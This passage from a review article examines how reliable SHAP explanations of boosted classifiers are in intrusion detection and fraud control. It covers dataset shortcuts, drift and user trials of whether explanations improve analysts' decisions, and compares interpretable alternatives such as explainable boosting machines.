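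Most of the conclusions about transparency go further than these checks allow. Srisumrith and Sodsee give their system ten out of ten for interpretability because of its SHAP analysis. But their SHAP chart describes a random forest trained on a different split of the data, so an analyst with an alert from the final XGBoost model would see an explanation of a different classifier. Zarkadis and Douligeris claim "solid proof of our model's internal decision mechanisms". They investigated why the model confuses two of the attacks and found that the attacks' feature values overlap, but their statistical test concerns the data and does not measure the accuracy of the explanations.

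Vela and Pellicer are more careful in places, warning that SHAP values don't show causes or prove malicious intent and acknowledging that no practising forensic examiner has tried the method. They found similar attributions for real attacks and for synthetic ones generated from the same dataset. A model that relied on a fault in the dataset's recordings would pass this check too if the synthetic attacks reproduced the fault.

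Of these four, only Bouke and colleagues measured a property of the explanations, namely how consistent the feature rankings were across five cross-validation runs. The average Spearman correlations between runs were 0.84 to 0.94 on three datasets. This is a fairly easy test, because any two runs shared three quarters of their training data.

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) assessed SHAP and three other methods for faithfulness, complexity, reliability and robustness, but on a neural network. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, included XGBoost in an audit on four traffic datasets. They compared the feature rankings from 66 pairs of set-ups on each dataset and found average Spearman correlations of only 0.26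 to 0.31. The top-five lists typically shared about two features. The set-ups differed in both the model and the explanation method, so the low agreement doesn't measure TreeSHAP's own reliability, but it does mean that the features a security team identifies as important depend heavily on the tools it picked.

A SHAP ranking can also be tested by using it to select features. Shaker, Al-Musawi and Hassan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain*, used SHAP with XGBoost to choose 12 of 77 flow features for detecting the stages of long, targeted intrusions. The smaller model reached a macro-averaged F1 of 94 percent, close to the 95.2 percent they report for an earlier study that used XGBoost on the same dataset. The selected features evidently contain most of the predictive information. But this selection would also keep a feature that predicts attacks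 only because of how the data was recorded.

### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the attack itself. SHAP is probably most useful in this field for showing developers these shortcuts before the classifier goes into use. The SHAP values don't need to be precise for this, since a row number used as a feature is a reason to stop if it appears anywhere near the top of the chart.

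Zarkadis and Douligeris removed the FlowID column, which is just an index, from the UAVIDS-2025 dataset after seeing it in the feature importances of an earlier study on the same data. Other benchmarks have less obvious faults.

| Feature | Dataset | Why it predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | CyberFlowIoT-GICAP | Each type of attack has its own recording period |
| Source address | CyberFlowIoT-GICAP | One machine sent 99.5% of the flows in six of the seven attack types |
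| Flow duration of zero | CICIDS2017 | Labelling faults make it sufficient to identify some attacks |
| Source time-to-live | UNSW-NB15 | The test network gave attack and benign traffic different values |

The last row gives an example of a shortcut in a SHAP chart. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that each router reduces by one. Bouke and colleagues found that in UNSW-NB15, this counter alone ranks a random attack above a random benign flow 98.9 percent of the time. In their SHAP chart for one attack, the largest bar was +12.9, for a feature that combines time-to-live with the connection's state, and the next was +6.9, for the source time-to-live. A contribution of 12.9 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 400,000. Few real signs of intrusion are that conclusive, so a bar this large is reason enough to check for a shortcut.

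*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) measures how much a shortcut can add to a score. It uses the CyberFlowIoT-GICAP benchmark in the table, which contains 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. LightGBM reached a macro-F1 of 92.6 percent with features that describe only the traffic's behaviour, and 99.3 percent with timestamps added. A linear model gained nothing from the timestamps. Trees can split the calendar into periods and apply different tests in each, which makes boosted classifiers particularly good at exploiting this kind of shortcut.

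Near-perfect scores on CICIDS2017 deserve the same suspicion. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) reports that an audit by Engelen and colleagues found classifiers could do well on the benchmark using the destination port alone. Bouke and colleagues cite the same audit on the zero-duration flows. Flow duration and destination port are among the top six features in Vela and Pellicer's chart. Vela and Pellicer regard the match between their top features and known signs of attack as perhaps their most practically significant result. Given the audit, the chart is at least as good a reason to retrain the model without those two features and compare the scores.

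Removing or blurring a suspicious feature may not eliminate the shortcut it provides. Hakim and colleagues replaced port numbers with four broad categories to prevent the classifier from memorising individual ports. Their SHAP analysis then showed that two of the best models, neither of them a boosted ensemble, relied overwhelmingly on the categories. The categories had preserved the shortcut, since the most influential one was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in a second network's, and 435 times as common as in a third's.

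Deleting every suspicious column can also remove real evidence. When Roy and Minu left out addresses, ports and protocol details, the classifier's recall fell from 28 percent to zero for DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine quietly contacts its controller. SHAP can show that a model uses a column, but someone who knows how the data was produced has to judge whether it should. Whoever controls a model or its background data can also make the attributions misleading.

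### Is port 654 a signal or an artefact?

Port 654, one of the top features for UAVIDS-2025, is harder to classify than a row number. It is the standard port for AODV, a protocol that drones and other moving nodes use to send data through one another. A drone that needs a route broadcasts a request, and other drones pass it on until it reaches the destination or a node that already has a route there.

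Some of the attacks in the dataset work through this process. *Distributed Intrusion Detection in Dynamic Networks of UAVs using Few-Shot Federated Learning* (2025), which used a different dataset, simulates a flooding attacker that sends route requests for random destinations and a blackhole attacker that draws traffic to itself and drops it. A column that marks routing messages should therefore help to detect such attacks, so its signal is partly real.

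But harmless drones also use port 654 to find routes. How strongly the port is evidence of an attack depends on how much benign routing traffic the dataset's creators recorded and how they labelled it. If 60 percent of blackhole flows in the training data use the port but only 1 percent of normal flows do, a classifier could treat the port as strong evidence of an attack. In a working network where 20 percent of normal flows use the port, a classifier that flagged every flow using it would flag all of those too. In a network with a different routing protocol, the port might never appear.

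Zarkadis and Douligeris treat port 654 as an ordinary feature. When they discuss single predictions, they read its presence as evidence for a blackhole attack and its absence as evidence for a wormhole attack. They leave tests on other datasets to future work, so their results don't show whether the port would matter as much elsewhere. Most likely, the port is a genuine marker of routing traffic, but its weight in the model is specific to this dataset. A developer could check by counting how often each class uses the port, testing whether the model still separates attacks from normal traffic among port-654 flows alone, and retraining without the port feature.

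*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* has a similar ambiguity. On the Kitsune dataset, source and destination ports were enough to detect scans with an F1 of 0.9997, but the score for telling all the attack types apart was only 0.39. The paper attributes the success to the variety of ports that a scan touches. That variety is a sound reason to count distinct ports, but a single flow has only one destination port and can't show it. Near-perfect detection from the raw port numbers may therefore depend partly on which ports appear in that recording.

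### New attacks and drift

Bouke and colleagues removed ports, addresses and timestamps from CICIDS2017 before training, and LightGBM still scored 0.999 in cross-validation. When they then trained it on data from Monday to Thursday and tested it on Friday's, it detected 8 percent of Friday's attacks, which were mostly of types that barely appeared in the training data.

The ranking of flows degraded much less than the alerts. A random attack on Friday still scored higher than a random benign flow about 84 percent of the time, but most attacks fell below the alert threshold. During a surge in which attacks made up 46 to 99 percent of the traffic, the classifier detected at most 0.5 percent of them. A new threshold calculated from the training data didn't help. In another test, the researchers left two attack families out of the training data, and the classifier detected none of the 159 flows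 from those families. Its weighted F1 was still 0.998 because almost all of the test traffic was benign.

The stable SHAP rankings did not reveal this failure because they came from random splits of the same five days. The explanations would have given analysts little help either, since the system explains only the alerts it raises, and it would have raised none for more than nine in ten of Friday's attacks.

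This also casts doubt on other near-perfect results. Srisumrith and Sodsee describe a chronological test on the fifth day, but their final test set contains almost exactly a tenth of every class in their sample, including attacks from earlier in the week, so it appears to be a random selection from all five days. Random selection puts flows from the same attack into both the training and the test data. In Roy and Minu's experiments, this raised the measured recall for attacks by up to 14 points compared with a test on separate recordings.

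A team can watch for drift by tracking the average SHAP value of each feature from week to week. A sudden change shows that the inputs have changed in a way that affects the score. The team can detect this without labels, but it needs labels to tell whether the classifier has become less accurate. In fraud control, labels can arrive weeks later, when customers dispute payments. The background data also become outdated. If they come from last spring, an interventional SHAP value explains why a payment looks unusual compared with last spring's payments.

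### Features that are hard to read

Many flow features are calculated from others, such as packet rate, which is the number of packets divided by the duration. Suppose a flow that triggers an alert has 2 packets in 0.001 seconds, a rate of 2,000 per second, and a background flow has 20 packets in 10 seconds, a rate of 2 per second. To explain the alert, interventional SHAP may combine the first flow's duration with the background flow's packet count and rate. The resulting flow has 20 packets in 0.001 seconds at a rate of 2 per second, which is arithmetically impossible.

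El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote down rules that hold for real traffic, such as the mean packet length never exceeding the maximum, and changed the explanation methods to follow them. Their version of Kernel SHAP repairs each artificial flow before running the model. Their version for tree ensembles only replaces the background data with benign data, so impossible combinations can still occur for a boosted classifier.

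Zarkadis and Douligeris used a simpler method, dropping features whose correlation with another feature was 0.7 or higher. This makes the chart easier to read, but the credit for a group of related measurements then goes to whichever one the developer kept. A team that does this should name the whole group on the analyst's screen.

Engineered features can sound more informative than they are. Bouke and colleagues calculate the entropy of packet sizes as ½ ln(2πeσ²), where σ is the standard deviation. This value rises whenever σ rises, so a tree can make the same splits with either one. An analyst who sees a bar labelled "entropy" may think it describes the structure of the traffic, when the model has only used the spread of packet sizes. Their flag entropy is more useful. In one alert, it contributed +3.2 and had a value of zero, meaning that every control flag in the flow was of the same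 type. An analyst can check that against the recorded packets.

Hashing causes a more basic problem in malware detection. Programs can call a vast number of different functions, so developers often hash the function names into a fixed number of columns. With 5,000 names and 1,000 columns, each column stands for five names on average. An analyst can't interpret a SHAP value of +1.2 for column 417 without knowing which names in the file belong to it. Even then, the model may have learned to associate the column with malware because of a different function that shares it. Developers may want to keep separate columns for the most common names if analysts will use the explanations.

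### Volume and speed

Bouke and colleagues measured about 19 microseconds for LightGBM to score a flow from CICIDS2017 on one processor core, including feature preparation. An exact SHAP explanation takes around a millisecond, roughly 50 times as long. At 10,000 flows per second, explaining every flow would occupy about ten cores, which is feasible but not useful, because nobody would read the results.

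Explaining only the alerts takes far less computing, but there may still be too many to read. In cross-validation, the same classifier raised a false alarm for 0.1 percent of benign flows. At 10,000 flows per second, that is 10 false alarms per second, or 864,000 a day. If an analyst spent two minutes on each, one day's false alarms would take 3,600 eight-hour shifts. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, only about 9 percent of alerts are real. SHAP values don't separate the real alerts from the false ones, because they explain the score whether or not it is correct.

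Grouping the alerts is therefore more urgent than explaining them faster. A scan of 1,000 ports can raise 1,000 alerts with nearly identical charts, and one explanation for the group that clearly shows the number of ports would help the analyst more. Having fewer alerts also makes more elaborate methods practical. The protocol-aware SHAP of El-Mahmoud and colleagues took between 0.25 and 2 seconds per explanation, which is too slow for every flow but acceptable for a few hundred cases a day.

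Some alerts matter again months later, for example when a customer disputes a blocked payment or a case goes to court. By then the team may have retrained the classifier, and a feature such as "payments in the past hour" will have a different value. Vela and Pellicer store each SHAP output with the model's settings, a digital fingerprint of the data and the time. A fraud team could do the same for every blocked payment if it also saves the feature values, the model and the background rows.

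## Whether SHAP explanations improve human decisions

Banks, hospitals and security teams often show a SHAP chart next to the model's score because they expect it to help the person who decides. Testing this requires comparing decisions made with the chart to decisions made from the score alone. Few researchers have done this with professionals who make such decisions, and those who have found no significant gain in accuracy.

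### What a fair test needs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) lists four requirements for these experiments. They should use the real task and measure success by what the organisation wants. The data should come from the place where people will use the model. The participants should be the people who normally do the work. The comparison should isolate the effect of the explanation and include enough cases to detect it.

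Many experiments replace the real task with an easier one, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's performance on the easier task did not predict whether explanations helped them with the real one. Asking people whether they like an explanation is no better, because their confidence can rise while their accuracy stays the same.

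In studies of whether SHAP explanations improve decisions, the choice of control group matters most. In an earlier experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during recorded operations better with a system that showed both a prediction and SHAP values than with no system. The prediction alone could account for the improvement.

### Early trials with students and fraud analysts

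Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a random forest's positive predictions were correct. The model used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each of ten cases twice, first with only the score and the feature values, which is the right control, and then with TreeSHAP values added. They were right 59 percent of the time without SHAP and 61 percent with it. A further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. However, the model had only five features, few enough for people to take in without help.

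A second experiment used 13 features and 57 participants, mostly graduate students. Again there was no significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude one. SHAP did change what people paid attention to. When judging one pupil's maths result, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large SHAP value for it.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in a working fraud system. Three professional analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer for which the prediction of the retailer's random forest was uncertain. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic set-up. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, which the first study had raised to 50 percent, and let analysts pass doubtful payments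 to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
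| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and random features | | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here. With a fraud rate of 15 percent, approving every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With their estimates of the costs, this is

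(0.8 × value of blocked genuine payments + 3 × value of approved frauds) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

The 4 in the denominator is the payment itself plus three times its value in expected future purchases. A blocked customer has a 50 percent chance of giving up on the purchase and a 10 percent chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. If frauds and genuine payments were equally large on average, approving everything would lose about 13 percent of revenue, compared with the analysts' 9 to 10 percent.

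By this measure, TreeSHAP was no better than the score alone or the sham explanations. The analysts noticed that the sham explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were about as good. TreeSHAP also slowed them down by 16 seconds per payment. About six of those seconds came from slightly more frequent referrals to the senior colleague, each counted as ten minutes. The analysts saw TreeSHAP before the other kinds of explanation, and they may have learned to ignore explanations later on.

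The share of frauds caught was 11 points lower with TreeSHAP, but that gap could easily be chance because there were only about 75 frauds in each condition. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Neither fraud trial showed that adding SHAP was better than giving analysts the score alone. In 2021 the score reduced accuracy and SHAP restored most of the loss, but Jesus and colleagues did not find a significant difference between SHAP and the score alone. In 2022 the score raised accuracy and SHAP added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in 2021 was part of the reason the results differed, because analysts who expect mostly genuine payments do badly when half are fraudulent. The change in the mix of payments does not explain the difference by itself. If we apply the analysts' 2022 error rates to a sample that is half fraud, accuracy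 is about 69 percent with the score and 64 percent with SHAP added, so SHAP still doesn't help. Chance may have played a large part in 2021, when the conditions had only 200 or 300 payments each.

### Eight variants and 3,735 case reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested whether the choice of SHAP variant matters. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, covering maternal health, German loan applicants, incomes, home-equity credit and real card payments. The predictions came from logistic regression or LightGBM. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

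Each participant saw cases with and without explanations. Each explanation combined a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The screen looked the same for all eight variants, which differed only in how they filled in unknown features.

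The results in the table are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Suppose a reviewer feels strongly confident in 40 percent of cases without an explanation, or odds of 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises the odds to 1.05, or a probability of 51 percent. A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each variant with no explanation, and are adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. The ratios for clarity compare each variant with the average explanation.

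| How the variant fills in unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear | Same top feature as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From background rows (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| From each column separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Given the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| From altered cases with another outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
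| From rows with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Uniformly between limits | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| With the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |

No variant significantly improved accuracy. Three variants, including conditional SHAP, raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. The increase for interventional SHAP was too small to distinguish from no effect, so the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is slightly too strong.

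The standard errors indicate how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. If reviewers are right in 75 percent of cases without an explanation, the 95 percent interval for their accuracy with interventional SHAP runs from about 61 to 77 percent, so a large gain is unlikely. For the variant that draws each column separately, the interval runs from 71 to 84 percent, so a useful gain remains possible. Professional analysts did not do clearly better or worse than the other participants, but most of the datasets were unrelated to their work.

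Oliveira e Silva and colleagues produced the values on the screen with a neural network trained to predict each variant's SHAP values, rather than with TreeSHAP, because they wanted all eight variants to run equally fast. The last column of the table shows how often the network's top feature matched the one from Kernel SHAP run with a large number of samples. The top features differed in about a fifth of cases for interventional SHAP and more than a third for conditional SHAP. The researchers consider this accurate enough to attribute the differences between variants to their definitions. That seems optimistic, particularly since two of the three variants that raised confidence most were also the two that the network predicted least accurately. Exact values might have helped people more, although the fraud analysts in the 2022 trial had real TreeSHAP values and did no better with them.

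### Quality metrics and what people find clear

Researchers usually compare explanation methods with automatic metrics, which are much cheaper than trials. A deletion test removes features in order of their attributed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. An insertion test adds them back in the same order. Other metrics measure how few features account for most of the total attribution (sparsity) or how much the values change after a small change to the input.

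Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such metrics predicted participants' ratings for individual cases. None predicted higher ratings of clarity or confidence, and participants tended to be less confident when explanations were sparser. The variant that used rows selected for their model outputs was the sparsest and did best on the insertion test, but participants were more likely than average to find it confusing.

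This is good evidence against choosing an explanation for analysts by its benchmark score. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the analysis used only clarity and confidence as outcomes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the metrics for debugging, where a developer wants to know whether the attributions match the model and analysts don't need to find them clear.

### From confidence to automation bias

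Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The concern is reasonable, but people can feel confident without relying on the machine. A direct test of reliance counts how often people accept the machine's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides these cases into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system did not flag.

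*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both missed attacks and false alarms, though it tested Microsoft's phishing agent rather than SHAP. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to triage emails with or without the agent's verdicts and written reasons. Bono deliberately included some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. When it called a harmless email malicious, the error rates were 54 percent with the agent and 48 percent without it, which is not a significant difference. The analysts saw the verdicts and reasons together, so the trial does not show which caused the extra misses. For a fraud team, the result suggests that a reassuring explanation of a low score could do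 more harm than an unconvincing explanation of a high one.

Evidence on explanations is mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A SHAP bar for "new device" might therefore help if the analyst can open the login history with one click, whereas a bar for variation in packet sizes is harder to check.

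Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) point out in *ContextBuddy* that experienced analysts may then trust the system too little.

### Alert triage

ContextBuddy is an assistant that learns which groups of features earlier investigators looked at and suggests the relevant ones for a new alert. Singh and colleagues trained it on simulated analysts, then tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts with all the features on screen and four with only the features ContextBuddy selected. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 percent with the selected features, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

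The improvement in these figures came from showing fewer and better-chosen features, not from adding SHAP explanations, since participants saw SHAP values for an XGBoost classifier in both conditions. In a third condition, participants could switch between the selection and the full set, and accuracy dropped back to 65.4 percent. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

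Each set of four alerts included one false alarm by the classifier. None of the 13 participants classified it correctly when they saw all the features and their SHAP values, but seven did when they saw ContextBuddy's selection. One alert per person is very little data, but the result does not support the idea that SHAP values alone help beginners spot a classifier's mistakes.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. None of the styles used SHAP, and every condition included some explanation, although the confidence display was close to a score alone.

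| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

"What if" statements, which describe what would change the verdict, raised accuracy by 13 points over the confidence display. This fits the argument that people often need to know how the model would behave, which SHAP values don't show. But the written reasons and "what if" statements may also have pointed out facts about the alert that participants would otherwise have missed, such as an address on a list of known threats. If so, the gain came from those facts rather than from insight into the model. The study had 24 participants and used partly artificial alerts, so it justifies testing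 such statements on a boosted classifier but doesn't yet justify preferring them.

Directing analysts' attention seems to help more reliably than breaking down a score. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83 percent of that gain came from leaving out emails the agent had classified as harmless. In interviews, the fraud analysts in the 2022 trial said the explanations helped them decide where to look, but they would have preferred an interface that highlighted the relevant parts of the payment so they didn't have to scan the rest.

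### Clinicians like SHAP, but do they decide better?

Medical studies mostly report what clinicians think of SHAP. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists several questionnaire studies of SHAP with boosted models that found favourable opinions, including a 2025 critical care study by Hur and colleagues. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats "increases trust" in the prediction. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the quick overview from the coloured bars. Many said that the explanations matched their experience, though one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value is.

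An explanation that matches a clinician's expectations is pleasant to read but may not improve the decision. It can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. To detect this, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong and record what clinicians do.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, came closer to a controlled study. They showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. Feature attributions raised trust and understanding more than rules or counterfactuals did. But the attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, and every participant saw explanations for every case. They did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions were correct. An expert had confirmed that all five patients in the study looked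 high-risk, as the model predicted, so the study could not show whether clinicians would trust an explanation of a false alarm.

None of these medical studies compares decisions made with SHAP explanations to decisions made from the score alone. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* uses SHAP to explain XGBoost and LightGBM models for intensive care, but acknowledges that nobody has evaluated how clinicians understand the output or whether it affects patients. The evidence available to hospitals is therefore limited to favourable opinions and trials from other fields that found no benefit.

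### Debugging, audit and contestation

Defenders of SHAP can reply that accuracy on individual cases is the wrong test, because the explanations could help developers, auditors and the people affected even if they don't change an analyst's decisions.

The case for using SHAP is strongest in debugging. SHAP plots revealed the swapped operating rooms and misconfigured hospital records described earlier, and showed how heavily an intrusion detector relied on a time-to-live counter. A developer also needs fewer good explanations than an analyst, because one useful chart among hundreds can lead to a fix that improves the model's later predictions.

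However, nobody in these examples compared developers who had SHAP with developers who had a simpler tool, which is sometimes enough. An ordinary list of feature importances revealed the row-number column in the drone dataset, for instance. Weerts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who could see a model's internal workings became worse at noticing its mistakes on unusual cases. But some participants in their own study trusted a prediction less when its SHAP values looked implausible, which is the reaction a developer needs.

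For audits, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) shows that an explanation can have a benefit that a trial of accuracy would miss. In this experiment on parole decisions, explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions, though participants agreed with the AI about as often with the explanations (57 percent of cases) as without them (59 percent). A general SHAP chart may not have the same effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations misled people into trusting a biased model.

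Evidence on contesting decisions comes from a hospital that introduced SHAP explanations for its nurses' work schedules. According to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). Interviews suggested that the explanations eased conflicts over shifts. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to open the explanations, and the researchers did not test whether the nurses understood them.

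Satisfaction is also an ambiguous measure when explanations are meant to help people challenge decisions, because an explanation that persuades people to accept an unfair schedule would raise satisfaction too. A better test would include some decisions known to be wrong, show one group the decisions with SHAP values and another group only the decisions, and count how many people in each group spot the errors and get them corrected.

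## What transparency costs in accuracy

Trials have found no accuracy gain from adding a SHAP chart to a score, and the chart leaves out much of the model. A team could instead use an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, whose full calculation people can read. Whether that makes sense depends largely on how much accuracy the team would lose.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would equal the model, so a team could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. Rudin doesn't think teams have to accept this to get better predictions, and she calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She says that on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better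 than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

Rudin's main example is again COMPAS, the reoffending score. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. A long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

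Rudin also thinks that reading a model helps people improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed false assumptions about the data, and correcting them improved performance significantly.

She also discusses facts that are not in the database. Suppose a customer has told the bank about a trip abroad, so the new country is no longer suspicious. In the original login model, a login from a new device in a new country has a margin of 2. An analyst who subtracts the country's SHAP value of 0.75 gets 1.25, but the model's margin for the same login from a familiar country is 0. With a scorecard, subtracting the country's points gives the exact score.

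### Replies from the other side

Rudin begins her argument by treating an incomplete explanation as a false one. SHAP values are correct but incomplete, so her warning applies to what readers infer from them, not to the values themselves.

Developers can also use SHAP charts for the repeated data cleaning that Rudin recommends, as the swapped operating rooms showed. And people can miss a readable model's mistakes, as they did in the experiment cited by Weerts and colleagues.

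The strongest reason to keep boosted trees has been accuracy. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) points out that additive models may struggle with complex interactions, and fraud is often visible only in combinations of signals. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application might need a black box, though she had not encountered one by 2018. Her claim is about what usually happens, so a team still has to test it on its own data.

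### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the closest interpretable relative of a boosted ensemble. Its margin is

F(x) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum runs over all features and the second over a small number of selected pairs. Each f is a lookup table with one number for each range of values, which a program can plot as a curve or, for a pair, as a heat map. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual implementation, in the open-source Python package InterpretML. Training works as follows:

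1. Start with every table at zero and calculate the remaining errors.
2. Fit a small tree to the errors using only the first feature, scale it down, and add it to that feature's table.
3. Update the errors, move on to the next feature, and start again after the last one. Repeat this for many rounds.
4. Fix the single-feature tables, look for the pairs that would reduce the remaining errors most, and fit their tables in the same way.

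Updating the features in turn keeps the effect from concentrating on one of several correlated features, as it can in ordinary boosting. If two features are identical and each step removes a share η of the remaining error, the first feature ends up with 1/(2 − η) of the total effect. That is 53 percent for η = 0.1 and just over 50 percent for η = 0.01.

An EBM with one pair can represent the original login model exactly, because that model has only a constant, two single-feature terms and one pair term. The reader still has to combine the tables to see that a new device matters only in a new country.

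A model limited to single features and pairs cannot represent three-way interactions. The earlier payment model had a margin of 8 if the device, country and payee were all new, and 0 otherwise. The best approximation with single features and pairs, measured by squared error, gives 7 when all three are new, 1 when two are, −1 when one is, and 1 when none is. It still gives a large score when all three are new, but it now scores a payment with nothing new higher than one where only the device is new.

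### Constraints on an ordinary boosted model

A team that already uses XGBoost can get some of these benefits by changing its settings. Limiting each tree to one split turns the ensemble into a generalized additive model, with one curve per feature. With 500 such trees and 30 features, the curves average about 17 steps each. At depth two, no leaf depends on more than two features, so the model is a sum of single-feature curves and two-feature interactions. But 30 features form 435 pairs, and training can use most of them.

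A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect. For example, a split on the payment amount might give leaf values of 0.2 for small payments and 0.6 for large ones. If the score may only rise with the amount, XGBoost accepts this split and would reject the reverse. It then keeps all later leaves on the small-payment side at or below the midpoint, 0.4, and all later leaves on the large-payment side at or above it. The finished ensemble never lowers the score when the amount rises and the other inputs stay the same. No number of SHAP values could establish that for every possible input. The guarantee does not cover a change that affects several inputs at once, such as a higher income that also alters the debt-to-income ratio.

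Interaction constraints limit which features may appear together on a path. If the team puts device and country in one group and leaves every other feature on its own, the margin is a function of device and country, plus one curve for each remaining feature. An auditor then knows that the time of day cannot change the effect of a new device.

### Scorecards and sparse trees

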